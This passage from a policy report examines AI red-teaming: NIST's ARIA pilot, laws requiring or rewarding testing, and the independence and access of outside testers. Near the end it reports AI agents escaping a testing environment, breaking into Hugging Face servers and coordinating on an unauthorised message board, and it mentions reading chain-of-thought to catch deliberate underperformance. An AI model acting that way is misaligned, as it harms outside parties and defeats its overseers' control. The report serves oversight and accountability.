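Independence is also optional. Practice 4.2 lists it with expertise and diversity as a factor to consider when choosing testers, so a developer that had considered independence could follow the recommendation with a team made up entirely of employees. CISA's definition is stricter on this point, but it appears in a blog post and does not oblige anyone to hire outsiders. Whoever commissions a test has to write all these terms into the contract.

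### How NIST used the method in its ARIA pilot

NIST launched ARIA in May 2024, and its first pilot, ARIA 0.1, combined three kinds of testing. In model testing, NIST gave each application a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to break the application's guardrails. In field testing, people used it for ordinary purposes and filled in a questionnaire afterward.

Developers submitted applications for one or more of three deliberately harmless tasks. A television guide had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, a meal planner had to respect dietary restrictions, and a travel planner called Pathfinder had to avoid inventing facts. NIST chose these tasks to stand in for more serious problems. A plot spoiler represented private, proprietary or dangerous information, and a bad recipe represented failures of personalisation such as harmful bias. For the travel planner, NIST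 gave testers the example of driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

Under the guardrails, an application failed if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information, so a television guide could not get a perfect score by refusing to discuss television. Practice 4.2 has no equivalent rule against withholding permitted information, so a developer who tests only whether attackers get through could improve the result by making the model refuse nearly everything.

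The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the red-teaming online in September and October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account. Any US resident aged eighteen or over could enrol, and 457 people did. They attacked three language models in a contest modelled on security competitions. Afterwards, NIST used a questionnaire to ask the red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort it had taken and whether it was obvious when they had succeeded.

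Seven annotators then made 1,582 judgements on 508 dialogues from the pilot. When asked whether a guardrail had been broken, four of them answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. They did not reach the question in another 223 cases because they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to the one before it. Of the 630 definite answers, 29% were "yes". The results that NIST labels as calibrated contain 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers, or 18% "yes". These percentages are not attack success rates, since more than one annotator sometimes judged the same dialogue and the total covers more than red-teaming. Still, trained people could not always decide even about recipes and plot spoilers, so grading will be harder for subjects where the right answer is in dispute.

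NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into an experimental score, the Contextual Robustness Index, which runs up to 10, with higher numbers for greater risk. It published three examples, all for the risk that an application is not valid or reliable:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
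| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task. Within each row, the overall score is the highest, and so the worst, of the three results. That score came from red-teaming only for the travel planner. For the television guide, it came from people who were just using the product. For the meal planner, it came from eight fixed prompts, including requests for a burger menu suitable for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease.

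This is useful but limited evidence that an adversarial test can look reassuring when a plain one does not. It comes from only eight prompts, and the score covers partly different questions for each of the three kinds of testing. Part of the red-teaming score, for instance, reflects how relevant the testers found the answers, so a score of 2.88 does not mean that 29% of attacks succeeded.

### The exercise that went unpublished

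NIST's other exercise that autumn had more realistic targets. It ran alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, between October 24 and 26, 2024. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers drew the red team from the 30 highest scorers in the online event and split it in two. Four companies or other owners volunteered office software with generative AI built in. Some of these systems could generate video from text, and some could answer questions about a set of documents.

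The testers tried to make the software produce harmful outputs in six risk categories from NIST's generative AI profile. They also judged whether the profile was useful as a guide for red-teamers.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* puts the number of participants at around 40 and describes the exercise as part of ARIA. The testers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. That was productive, but the count doesn't measure how unsafe the products were without the number of attempts, the severity of each failure and the rules for counting failures.

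The report never came out. One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), dating the decision to around January 2025, the month of Trump's inauguration, and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. Wired made the story public that August. The reason the report stayed unpublished is much less certain than the fact that it did. The Decoder gives political pressure as the reported reason, and the participant's hint is not evidence of who decided what.

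A year after the event, Kennedy and colleagues published an outline of its design that thanked their colleagues at NIST but still called the government partner "undisclosed." The owners of the four systems may have received the findings, which could have helped them make their products safer. But government involvement did not give outsiders a right to the results. Other companies with similar software did not get the list of 139, and the public did not get the testers' verdict on NIST's guidance.

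### NIST's work in 2025 and 2026

CAISI, the unit that inherited AI 800-1, has continued to use red-teaming, mainly for security. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes research with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI developers. The research used data from a large public contest in which people attacked AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. Such contests fit the general public type in NIST's profile, although entrants are often very skilled.

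Much of NIST's other recent work concerns measurement more broadly. Its project list includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and an agreement for CAISI to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that agencies may buy. That agreement could matter more to a federal buyer than any definition of red-teaming, because it involves testers in the purchase itself. NIST has also published AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4, on the difficulties of monitoring systems after deployment.

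The evaluation platform that NIST launched in July 2026 belongs to this line of work. In its plan for the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST (2026) describes a closed environment in which it tests models on data their developers have never seen, so that developers cannot train models on the questions. Outside organisations supply a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores and their uncertainty on a leaderboard.

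AITE provides a neutral tester and published results that outsiders can compare, neither of which Practice 4.2 requires. But it is a benchmark in which nobody tries to make the models fail. Participation is voluntary, and the platform started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first tasks, which involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tasks eventually, but the pace depends on its capacity and how many organisations take part.

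NIST published a draft of AI 200-2 in August for organisations that want to design their own tests, and the comment period ended on October 6. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a four-stage method, called TEVV-Athlon, for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, validation and verification, the family of methods to which NIST and CISA both assign red-teaming.

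Two drafts from November are closer to a red team's daily work. NIST (2026) announced the first on November 9. It is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a new index for attacks on agents. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so a tester could use it to find the kinds of attack an exercise left out. Following Trump's order, NIST now writes "SI" instead of "AI". Comments are open until December 18.

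The second draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came from CAISSI on November 24. It seeks public comment on how to measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. Measuring uplift puts AI 800-1's concept of marginal risk into practice. A red team can show that a model will give instructions for a weapon, but only a comparison with people who have no model can show whether the instructions made any difference. Neither draft replaces Practice 4.2, so a buyer in December 2026 is still using the January 2025 draft for guidance on how to conduct a red-team exercise.

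## Laws that require red-teaming or reward it

NIST's guidance on red-teaming is optional unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Several governments have now written red-teaming, or something close to it, into law. The European Union requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models. Colorado and Texas wrote legal defences for companies that find their own violations by red-teaming. California makes developers publish what they learn about catastrophic risks but lets them choose the method. These laws differ mainly in who must test, who does the testing, who sees the result and what happens after a bad one.

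### Biden's reporting duty

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Until the department set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

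The companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft of the model, and the model's performance in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. NIST had not written that guidance yet, so the order included a stopgap. In the meantime, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to develop, obtain or use biological weapons;
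- whether it could find software vulnerabilities and write programs to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could copy or spread itself.

The stopgap covered only tests that a company had conducted. A developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had nothing to report about it, and arguably broke no rule. This probably mattered little for the leading companies, which had promised the White House three months earlier to red-team their models, but it would have mattered more for a newcomer that had made no such promise. NIST published only drafts of its misuse guidelines before Trump rescinded the order, so the stopgap probably applied until then.

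The company chose the testers, and the results went to the government but not to the public. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when the order ended.

### The unpublished White House framework

Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model and uses classified benchmarks to measure hacking ability. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the benchmarks determine which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and can help the government choose the trusted partners who get access to the model next.

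This is benchmarking more than red-teaming, because a hacking benchmark tests how well the model attacks other systems, while a red team attacks the model itself. If a model completes 90 of 100 hacking tasks, the score shows that it could be dangerous in the hands of a criminal, but it doesn't show whether a criminal could get past the safeguards meant to stop it from helping. Testers can learn that only by trying to get past the safeguards themselves. Government testers may well do so during the 30 days, but the order does not require it. The Congressional Research Service adds that companies that take part may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, so officials might also learn about the safeguards second-hand.

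The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished in August. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the administration has no plans to publish it, and much of the industry does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended briefings at the White House on August 4. Their account, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), has these main points:

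- The framework covers only closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying parameters to themselves) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

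Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This timing suits red teams, which learn most from attacking the safeguards that users will encounter. But flaws found shortly before launch are expensive to fix, and a voluntary scheme doesn't oblige the developer to delay release.

Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot take the copies back, and users can remove the safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

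In September a coalition from the left and the right called on the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Keeping the hacking tasks secret is reasonable, because developers could train their models on published ones. It is much less clear why the procedure has to be secret, including who reviews a model and what a developer can do if it disagrees. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know about it.

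The critics also object to how the order divides the work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon, assess models first. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would be an improvement, though the public might not learn any more than it does now.

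The order does not settle who has the final say on release. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the government had finished testing, or if the testers and the developer disagreed about a fix. On paper, the developer could go ahead. Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, over concerns that it would hold back innovation.

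The government has intervened anyway. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, it apparently did so because another company had warned of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. The warning closely resembled a red-team finding, but it reached the government outside any testing programme.

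Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model more widely after the administration approved this in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, but its central point seems right, since OpenAI itself announced that the government had requested the limit.

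These were serious consequences, but a developer could not have known in advance which finding would trigger them. Officials had not finished the framework, so neither episode is an example of its use.

The White House added another voluntary arrangement on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with Trump. It calls for internal controls on advanced models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, and the auditor still reports to people inside the company.

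### Defences in Colorado and Texas

A company that red-teams its own product takes a legal risk, because if the testers find unlawful discrimination, their report could become evidence in court that the company knew about it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing. Colorado and Texas tried to change that incentive by giving companies a defence if they find a violation themselves.

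Colorado's SB 24-205, as the governor signed it in May 2024, covers AI systems that help to make important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers and users of these systems must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company sued by the state attorney general has a defence if it can prove that it discovered and cured the violation through users' feedback, an internal review, or adversarial testing or red-teaming "as those terms are defined or used by" NIST. It must also prove that it otherwise complies with NIST's risk management framework or a recognised equivalent.

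Suppose a lender's testers submit 500 pairs of loan applications that are identical except for the applicants' names, and find that the system rejects people with Hispanic names more often. The lender fixes the system, and a year later the attorney general sues over the earlier rejections. The testing probably counts as red-teaming under the wording in NIST's online glossary, because it was a structured search for flaws, but probably not under the narrower meaning in NIST's ARIA pilot, where people attack an application's guardrails. The phrase "defined or used" lets the lender argue for either meaning.

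The lender may not need that argument, because an internal review would give it the same defence. The provision's main weakness as an incentive to red-team is that a cheaper method gives a company the same protection if it finds the violation.

Colorado's legislature postponed the state's AI law from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and Pillsbury (2026) reports that the US Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against it. So a company should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 defence.

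Texas's HB 149, in force since January 1, 2026, is more generous. A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". This protection does not depend on curing the violation, although the attorney general must separately give a company 60 days to do so before suing. The clause also does not tie red-teaming to NIST's definition. A company that relies on an internal review must substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework, but one that relies on red-teaming need not, so Texas, unlike Colorado, gives companies a reason to prefer red-teaming.

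The Texas defence may matter less than it seems, because the law mainly prohibits intentional wrongs, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a company is unlikely to discover its own intent by red-teaming.

Neither state requires a company to red-team its system or to use outside testers. But under Colorado's 2024 text, a company that discovers that its system has caused discrimination must tell the attorney general within 90 days, even if nobody has sued. A developer that learns this from its own testing must also tell the businesses it knows are using the system. In both states, the attorney general can demand information about a system before the company has raised any defence.

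### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and update it every year. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists independent assessments as a required part of the framework. The statute is slightly looser, requiring developers to describe their approach to using third parties.

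SB 53 does not prescribe red-teaming, so a developer could assess its models mainly with benchmarks. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is unusual, because most rules on testing apply only when a developer releases a model. According to Brookings, developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

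The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for example if a developer publishes false statements about its risks or does not follow its own framework. A bad test result is not itself a violation. If a red team gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the developer can describe the finding, apply its framework's rule, and release the model if the rule allows it. The law makes it harder for developers to hide problems or lax frameworks.

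New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way from January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature's first version would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that removed the prohibition and brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois passed a similar bill, SB 315, which was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three.

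### The European duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit red-teaming requirement in these laws. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

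The Act lets a provider use its own staff for these tests. The provider's technical documentation must describe any internal or external adversarial testing. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation, but the public has no right to see it.

A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 is stricter about who does the testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, as well as running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early enough and could not find any. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

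The first exception saves a company from paying for the same test again after a trivial update, but the company itself initially judges whether the two models are similarly safe. The second exception is realistic, because few people are qualified to test whether a model can help with nerve agents. This exception could become a loophole if companies offered terms that no good evaluator would accept.

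Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, with their evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

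On paper, this is the strongest Western regime, because it requires testing and lets a regulator see the results and remove the model. But neither the Act nor the code sets a pass mark. Under the code, companies define their own levels of acceptable risk, and the AI Office has to judge whether those levels and the tests behind them are good enough. If a red team gets past the safeguards in 30 of 400 attempts, a company could argue that the remaining risk is tolerable, and the AI Office would need considerable expertise to prove it wrong.

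### China's pass marks

China sets numerical standards for acceptable AI behaviour, which the EU and the American states have avoided. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document specifying how to carry out the assessment. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

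The 2024 document required a company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk. These include discrimination and violations of privacy, but also content that undermines "core socialist values". The company then had to run these tests on the model:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Are the answers to the test questions acceptable? | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
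| Does the model refuse questions it should refuse? | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Does the model answer questions it should not refuse? | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company could do the assessment itself or hire someone else, but the authorities received the results and could run their own tests. A service that failed could not register, so it could not legally launch.

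This test is a benchmark, and a rather weak one for finding unknown flaws, because the company writes its own questions. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, even if all 100 involved the same serious danger. The test is also partly a censorship tool, because the model must answer some questions about China's political system and history while staying within official limits.

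The scheme still has two features that American and European rules lack. Developers know before the test what counts as failure, and the cap on refusals prevents them from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. A democratic regulator could adopt both features without adopting the list of prohibited subjects.

### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace the voluntary arrangements with a federal testing requirement. They disagree about whether the government or private companies should do the testing and whether a bad result should block a model's release.

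The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the government do the testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before release. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Hawley supported Trump's June order but said he "would go farther" and make such monitoring mandatory.

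The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies on private auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), every large frontier developer would have to hire one or more CAISI-licensed "independent verification organizations" to check how well it was managing catastrophic risks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that these checks would take place twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked, with a report to the director each time. The organisations could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to do so if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The provisions would expire after three years.

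The Institute for Law & AI notes that the draft would move CAISI out of NIST, give it $100 million a year and put it in charge of the audits. CAISI would have to grow to do this job.

The draft drew criticism for doing too little and too much. A sympathetic essay, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, describes it as a bill for visibility, not control. If an audit goes badly, the developer faces disclosure and penalties but can still release the model. Industry critics objected to what one called an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Examiner gives the penalty as $1 million per violation, while the Future of Privacy Forum gives it as up to $1 million per day. The difference matters because a large developer could treat a single $1 million payment as a minor cost of launching on time.

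On July 23, seven weeks after the draft according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced its part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office specifies that the count includes later substantial modifications as well as the original training, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by training a model in two stages.

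Even supporters of the bill differ over CAISI's role. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that CAISI should supply testing methods that everyone respects, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. A good reason for this separation is that companies give CAISI access to their models voluntarily, and might be less forthcoming with an agency that could also penalise them. But if CAISI only supplied methods, it could not make anyone use them.

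The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, without the power to block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute points out that this requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allowed. But it suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. By November, CAISI had become a tiny division without a permanent leader, so the staffing problem looks decisive for now.

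The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to are still notoriously difficult to build. Licensing can exclude plainly unqualified assessors, but it cannot solve this problem, which qualified assessors face too.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models, a power the House draft lacked. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators, who included Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not agreed on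 who would run the tests.

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight, and argued that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose. The demand about state law matters in practice because states have already enacted defences and disclosure rules, and a federal replacement might be weaker.

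Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill in Congress. Requiring proof in court would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic had experienced a sudden suspension in June. But red-team results are rarely conclusive enough to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, so the government would probably lose many cases in which caution was justified. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to revise that wording.

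Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the newest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules. Jacobs, a Democrat, argues that no industry should police itself. Maloy, a Republican, stresses clear rules for companies and "an outside set of eyes" to check their work. The sponsors are still seeking comments on the text, so it is too early to judge how independent the outside reviewers would be or how bad a result would have to be before the government could act.

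### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must test | Who does the testing | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | No clear duty to test; developers had to report the tests they ran | The developer or testers it chose | The federal government | Nothing automatic; the developer had to describe its fixes |
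| US Executive Order 14409 (since June 2026) | Nobody; access is voluntary | Federal agencies | Government reviewers; benchmarks are classified | No published rule; officials have separately used export controls and informal requests |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies, by promise | Internal teams and an external auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | The company promises to fix the problem |
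| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024 text) | Nobody has to red-team; doing so can support a defence | Anyone the company chooses | The attorney general, within 90 days if the company discovers discrimination; the court, if the company uses the defence | A duty to report the discrimination; a defence, if the company cures the violation and follows a recognised framework |
| Texas HB 149 (since January 2026) | Nobody has to red-team; doing so can support a defence | Anyone the company chooses | The attorney general, who can demand information in an investigation; the court, if the company uses the defence | Protection from liability for the violation it found |
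| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Large frontier developers, by a method they choose | The developer, which must describe its use of third parties | The public, in summary; a state office for internal use | Nothing automatic; penalties for false statements or for ignoring its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Much as in California | The public, in summary; a state office for incidents | Much as in California |
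| EU AI Act, Article 55 (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of models with systemic risk | The provider, plus outsiders under the voluntary code, with exceptions | The AI Office | A duty to reduce the risk; possible fines, restriction or recall |
| China's security assessment (2024 document) | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | The provider or an assessor it hires; the authorities can retest | The authorities | No registration, so no legal launch |
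| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Large frontier developers | Private organisations with a CAISI licence | CAISI's director | Disclosure, penalties and referral to attorneys general, but no block on release |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, November 2026) | Frontier developers | Outsiders, in a role still to be settled | Still to be settled | Civil penalties for violations; an emergency power to stop dangerous models |

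## Choosing an outside team and giving it access

Most AI laws now in force let developers test with their own staff, so a buyer or regulator who wants outside testers usually has to arrange for them. The best reason to use outsiders is that people who build a system together tend to share assumptions about it. Engineers who taught a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests in English may never think of asking in Zulu. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses in less widely used languages among the flaws that outside researchers found in models already on the market. Outsiders also have less of a stake in launching on time.

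But outsiders know less about the system, and may spend their first week working out what the engineers could have told them in an hour. They also depend on the developer for almost everything they need. A developer that dislikes a team's questions can give it less time or an older version of the model, or not invite the team back.

### Grading independence

A team's independence depends on who selects the testers, pays them, sets their task, and can stop them from publishing. A crude but useful measure is how many of these roles the developer fills.

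| Testers | Who selects them | Who pays | Who sets the task | Who can silence them | Developer's control, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, as employer | 4 |
| Contractor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, by contract | 4 |
| Non-profit evaluator, by invitation | The developer | Donors or the developer | Mostly the evaluator | The developer, if it can veto publication | 1 to 3 |
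| Government institute | The government, with the developer's consent if testing is voluntary | Taxpayers | The institute | The government, and the developer if their agreement allows it | 0 to 2 |
| Unpaid researcher | Nobody | Nobody, or a university | The researcher | Nobody directly, but the developer can close accounts or threaten to sue | 0 or 1 |

The contract matters more than the type of organisation. A security firm that scores 4 when the developer hires it could score 0 if a banking supervisor hired it. The last of the four questions probably matters most for accountability, because readers can allow for a tester's funding if they know about it, but not for findings they never see.

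OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. Independent laboratories test early versions of a model with their own methods. Other reviewers check OpenAI's methods instead of repeating its tests. Subject specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it helps. OpenAI uses "red teaming" for a separate activity, stress-testing particular safeguards, so a customer who asks only for red-team results might not get the laboratories' findings.

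OpenAI offers to pay all these assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result. The publication terms are less reassuring, because assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after such a review.

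One of the contract excerpts OpenAI released treats the outputs of any unreleased model version as confidential. Developers do not normally release the version without safeguards, so testers who got it to write a working recipe for a toxin might need permission to publish that fact, even after the ordinary version was on sale. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Developers have good reasons to remove dangerous details and trade secrets from a report, but a better clause would limit their review to those two things and set a deadline for it.

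Non-profit evaluators can depend on a developer in less obvious ways, such as using its AI to investigate it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) reports that the investigators used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's AI services and warned that this could weaken their investigation. Investigators who use a company's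 AI to sift the evidence against that company may miss whatever the AI misreads.

According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight, although some press reports called this work an audit. A buyer who sees "tested by METR" in a developer's documents should not treat it as a certification.

Government institutes do not need the developer's money, but those that test under voluntary agreements, such as CAISI, need its consent. A government can also silence its own testers, and official involvement does not guarantee a public report. NIST's 2024 exercise, for example, went unpublished. Unpaid researchers are the most independent but have the least access. Whoever commissions a test should first find a team whose findings the developer cannot veto, and then bargain for access on the team's behalf.

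### What each level of access reveals

A tester with only the public version of a chatbot sees what any user sees. If the chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the information, was trained to refuse, or never received the question because a filter blocked it. Limits on prompts per account may also keep the sample small. Because this testing can begin only after release, criminals can already exploit any flaw the tester finds.

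A team can answer some of these questions by testing a version of the model without safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only" because they train it to answer any request. Testing the model both with and without safeguards, as NIST suggests, shows how far safety depends on them. The team can also switch the filters on and off to see which of them work. OpenAI gave outside cybersecurity and biosafety testers both kinds of model. It also let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, where a tester may notice that the model is deliberately underperforming.

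The third kind of access is to internal records, including filter settings, descriptions of the training data, lists of known weaknesses and the developer's own test results. A team can use these records to test the most likely weak points first and to check the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to such material as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

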